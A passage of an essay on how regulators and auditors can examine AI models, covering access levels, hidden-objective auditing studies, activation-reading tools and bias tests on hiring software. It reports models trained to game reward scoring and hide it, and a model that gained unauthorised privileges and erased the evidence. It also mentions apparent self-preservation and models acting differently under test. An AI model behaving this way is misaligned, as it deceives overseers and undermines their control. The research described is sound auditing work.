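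Retraining can expose abilities that a developer has only suppressed. For example, an auditor might take a model that refuses to explain how to make a poison and retrain a copy on a few dozen harmful examples. If the copy then answers, the original still had the knowledge, which matters if anyone might steal the weights or if customers can retrain the model themselves. Without access to the system's internals, the auditor might be unable to tell whether the refusal came from the model or from a separate filter that a customer could switch off.

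Casper and colleagues also give an example in which a model's internals could provide evidence that a fault is absent. An auditor wants to know whether a model flatters users by giving conservatives and liberals different answers. She can't rule this out by testing conversations, because the next one might be different. But if no probe can detect a user's politics from the model's activations, the model can hardly adapt its answers to them. In practice, though, a failed probe may only mean that the auditor built a poor one.

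*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. Black-box results are direct evidence of how the system behaves and don't depend on any theory of how the model works. The developer also runs less risk of a leak. This position is compatible with that of Casper and colleagues, who also consider queries useful. A regulator that can get only one kind of access should probably start with queries, but it shouldn't accept a clean result as proof that the system lacks a dangerous ability.

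Companies' main objection to deeper access is that auditors could leak the model. Casper and colleagues propose that auditors run their analyses through a special interface or work on the company's premises, as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors do at nuclear plants. Financial auditors already handle secrets under contracts and professional rules. Some seemingly harmless information could still let an outsider reconstruct the weights, so someone would have to settle disputes about individual requests.

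They also want every audit report to state what access the auditors had. This would take almost no effort, and without it a reader cannot tell whether auditors who found no problem spent a week chatting with the model or months examining its weights. The AI Office, which can demand access to general-purpose models, could do the same in anything it publishes about its own evaluations.

### Searching for a hidden aim

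*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) describes an Anthropic experiment that tested auditors. The researchers trained a language model to exploit errors in the software that scores answers during training, so it learned to produce whatever the software overrated, whether or not users would like it. They then trained it to conceal this aim when asked. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what they were looking for.

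Three of the four teams found the aim. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only query the model. The result fits the argument of Casper and colleagues, but it comes from only four teams and one model. It also doesn't show whether the successful teams needed the weights, because they had the training data too. If a team finds documents in that data about the scoring software's errors, it has a strong clue before it examines any activations.

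In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made the comparison on a larger scale. They trained 56 versions of a language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's interests. They also trained the models not to confess. They used an AI agent as the investigator instead of human teams, so they could repeat each investigation 16 times with different tools. The agent had ten guesses at the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any was right.

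| Investigator's tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus many raw texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus many samples in which the model writes the user's part | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus many answers whose opening words the investigator dictates | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus changes to activations meant to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

A second AI model wrote the varied prompts for the three successful methods. When the investigator had to write its own prompts, these methods were no better than ordinary chat. The methods worked because they took the model out of its usual role. For example, one model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. The investigator rarely noticed this until it had the model write the user's part. The model then invented users who claimed to work for Anthropic, so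 the investigator knew what to test.

Tools that used the internals were less successful. The last one in the table hindered the investigator, who wasted time on faults that it led models to admit to but that they didn't have. The five white-box tools helped most with models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker training against confession. They raised the average success rate on these models from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. No tool of any kind beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points on the hardest models.

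This weakens the claim that auditors mainly need to see inside a model, but does not refute it. Sheshadri and colleagues did not test retraining or attacks calculated from the weights, and an auditor with white-box access can also use every black-box method. The three best methods need more than a public chat window, which doesn't let users dictate the start of an answer or remove the chat format. A regulator that asks for access through an ordinary customer interface could miss the most productive tests.

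The success rates may not hold in real audits. The researchers implanted each behaviour deliberately with narrow training, which may leave clearer traces than a fault that develops on its own. But their investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and stronger models would probably find more.

### Turning activations into words

Interpretability researchers once put much of their hope in sparse autoencoders, which try to recover the missing table from the forklift example by breaking activations into separate features. One AuditBench model expressed scepticism about laws on AI, and the investigator's success rose from 1 of 16 runs to 8 when a sparse autoencoder pointed it towards features related to regulation. With several other tools, it succeeded in 14 or 15. Shah and Farquhar report that their team tried sparse autoencoders on various practical tasks, got mostly negative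 results and moved most of its effort elsewhere. Attribution graphs, which trace how features lead to an output, could explain only a minority of prompts in 2025, according to *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2025).

The newest widely used tool is the natural language autoencoder, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how two language models are trained together. One describes an activation in words, and the other reconstructs the activation from that description alone. Both models score higher when the reconstruction is closer to the original, so a good description must contain much of the information in the activation.

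Anthropic uses the tool to audit models before release. Bazzani and Mossing report that during the training of Claude Opus 4.8, the tool revealed cases where the model seemed to be reasoning about a grader that neither the prompt nor the answer mentioned. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview gained privileges it should not have had and then removed the evidence. The tool's output described the clean-up as an attempt to avoid detection. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that agents using the tool also outperformed other methods at investigating a deliberately misaligned model, and could succeed without the training data.

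However, the descriptions often contain false statements, because the training rewards a description for helping to rebuild the activation, and a false or irrelevant phrase can do that. When Bazzani and Mossing penalised false claims throughout training, the descriptions became vague. Penalising false claims only for a short period at the end made the checkable claims more accurate, with little loss elsewhere.

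The researchers also gave a small model, Qwen3-8B, essays written in English by native speakers of nine languages and asked it to name each writer's native language. The model was more accurate when it read the tool's descriptions of its own activations than when it read the essays. A model can therefore contain information about a job applicant's origin that it can't report when asked. An auditor who found such information in a program that reads cover letters would know which groups to compare, but not whether the information affected anyone's score.

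The tool helped much less with the question that matters most to a rejected applicant, which is whether the result would have been different without her career gap. Bazzani and Mossing tested whether it could reveal that a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer, and none of their improvements to the tool raised its score on this test much. They cite another 2026 study, by Karvonen and colleagues, in which several tools that read activations were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether a change to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. Anyone who can query the model can test this directly by changing the prompt and comparing the outputs.

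Shah and Farquhar's team now judges interpretability by whether it solves a practical problem, an approach it calls pragmatic. Its researchers helped build probes that detect misuse of Google's models. They also investigate suspicious incidents, including one in which a model seemed to be trying to preserve itself. They traced its behaviour to ambiguous instructions. Careful study of this kind can establish what happened in a particular case, but it does not give authorities a routine way to obtain the reason for any output they choose.

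### What outsiders can establish anyway

Authorities can still learn a good deal about a language model's decisions by testing it. Matched CVs work as well on a language model as on any other program, if the tester repeats each input several times and uses the same version of the model as the company. Models may behave differently when they detect a test, so some inputs should look like the ones the model handles in ordinary use.

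An authority that has records of real people can also compare error rates by group, as ProPublica did with COMPAS, without understanding the model's weights. For a hiring program, someone must first judge which of the rejected applicants were suitable. If the authority asks recruiters who share the program's bias, they will count some of its wrongful rejections as correct.

Training data can suggest where a disparity came from. Casper and colleagues cite researchers who searched widely used datasets and found hateful and abusive material that others had overlooked. For a hiring tool, the most revealing data may be the few thousand examples the firm used to adapt a general model. If an inspector finds that many of them describe people with career gaps as uncommitted, those examples are a likely cause. The firm can test this by adapting the model again without them and scoring the same CVs.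 Running the same kind of test on the original model's training data would be too expensive, because it would mean retraining the model on trillions of words.

Change records can be even more useful, partly because the firm gives the language model written instructions that anyone can read, and may revise them many times a year. Suppose the records show that an engineer added the sentence "Prefer candidates with continuous recent employment" on 3 March, and that from the next day applicants with career gaps scored eleven points lower on average. If the firm has kept the earlier version, an inspector can score the same CVs with and without the sentence. If removing it restores the eleven points, she can order the firm to take it out, even though neither she nor the firm can trace what the sentence did inside the model.
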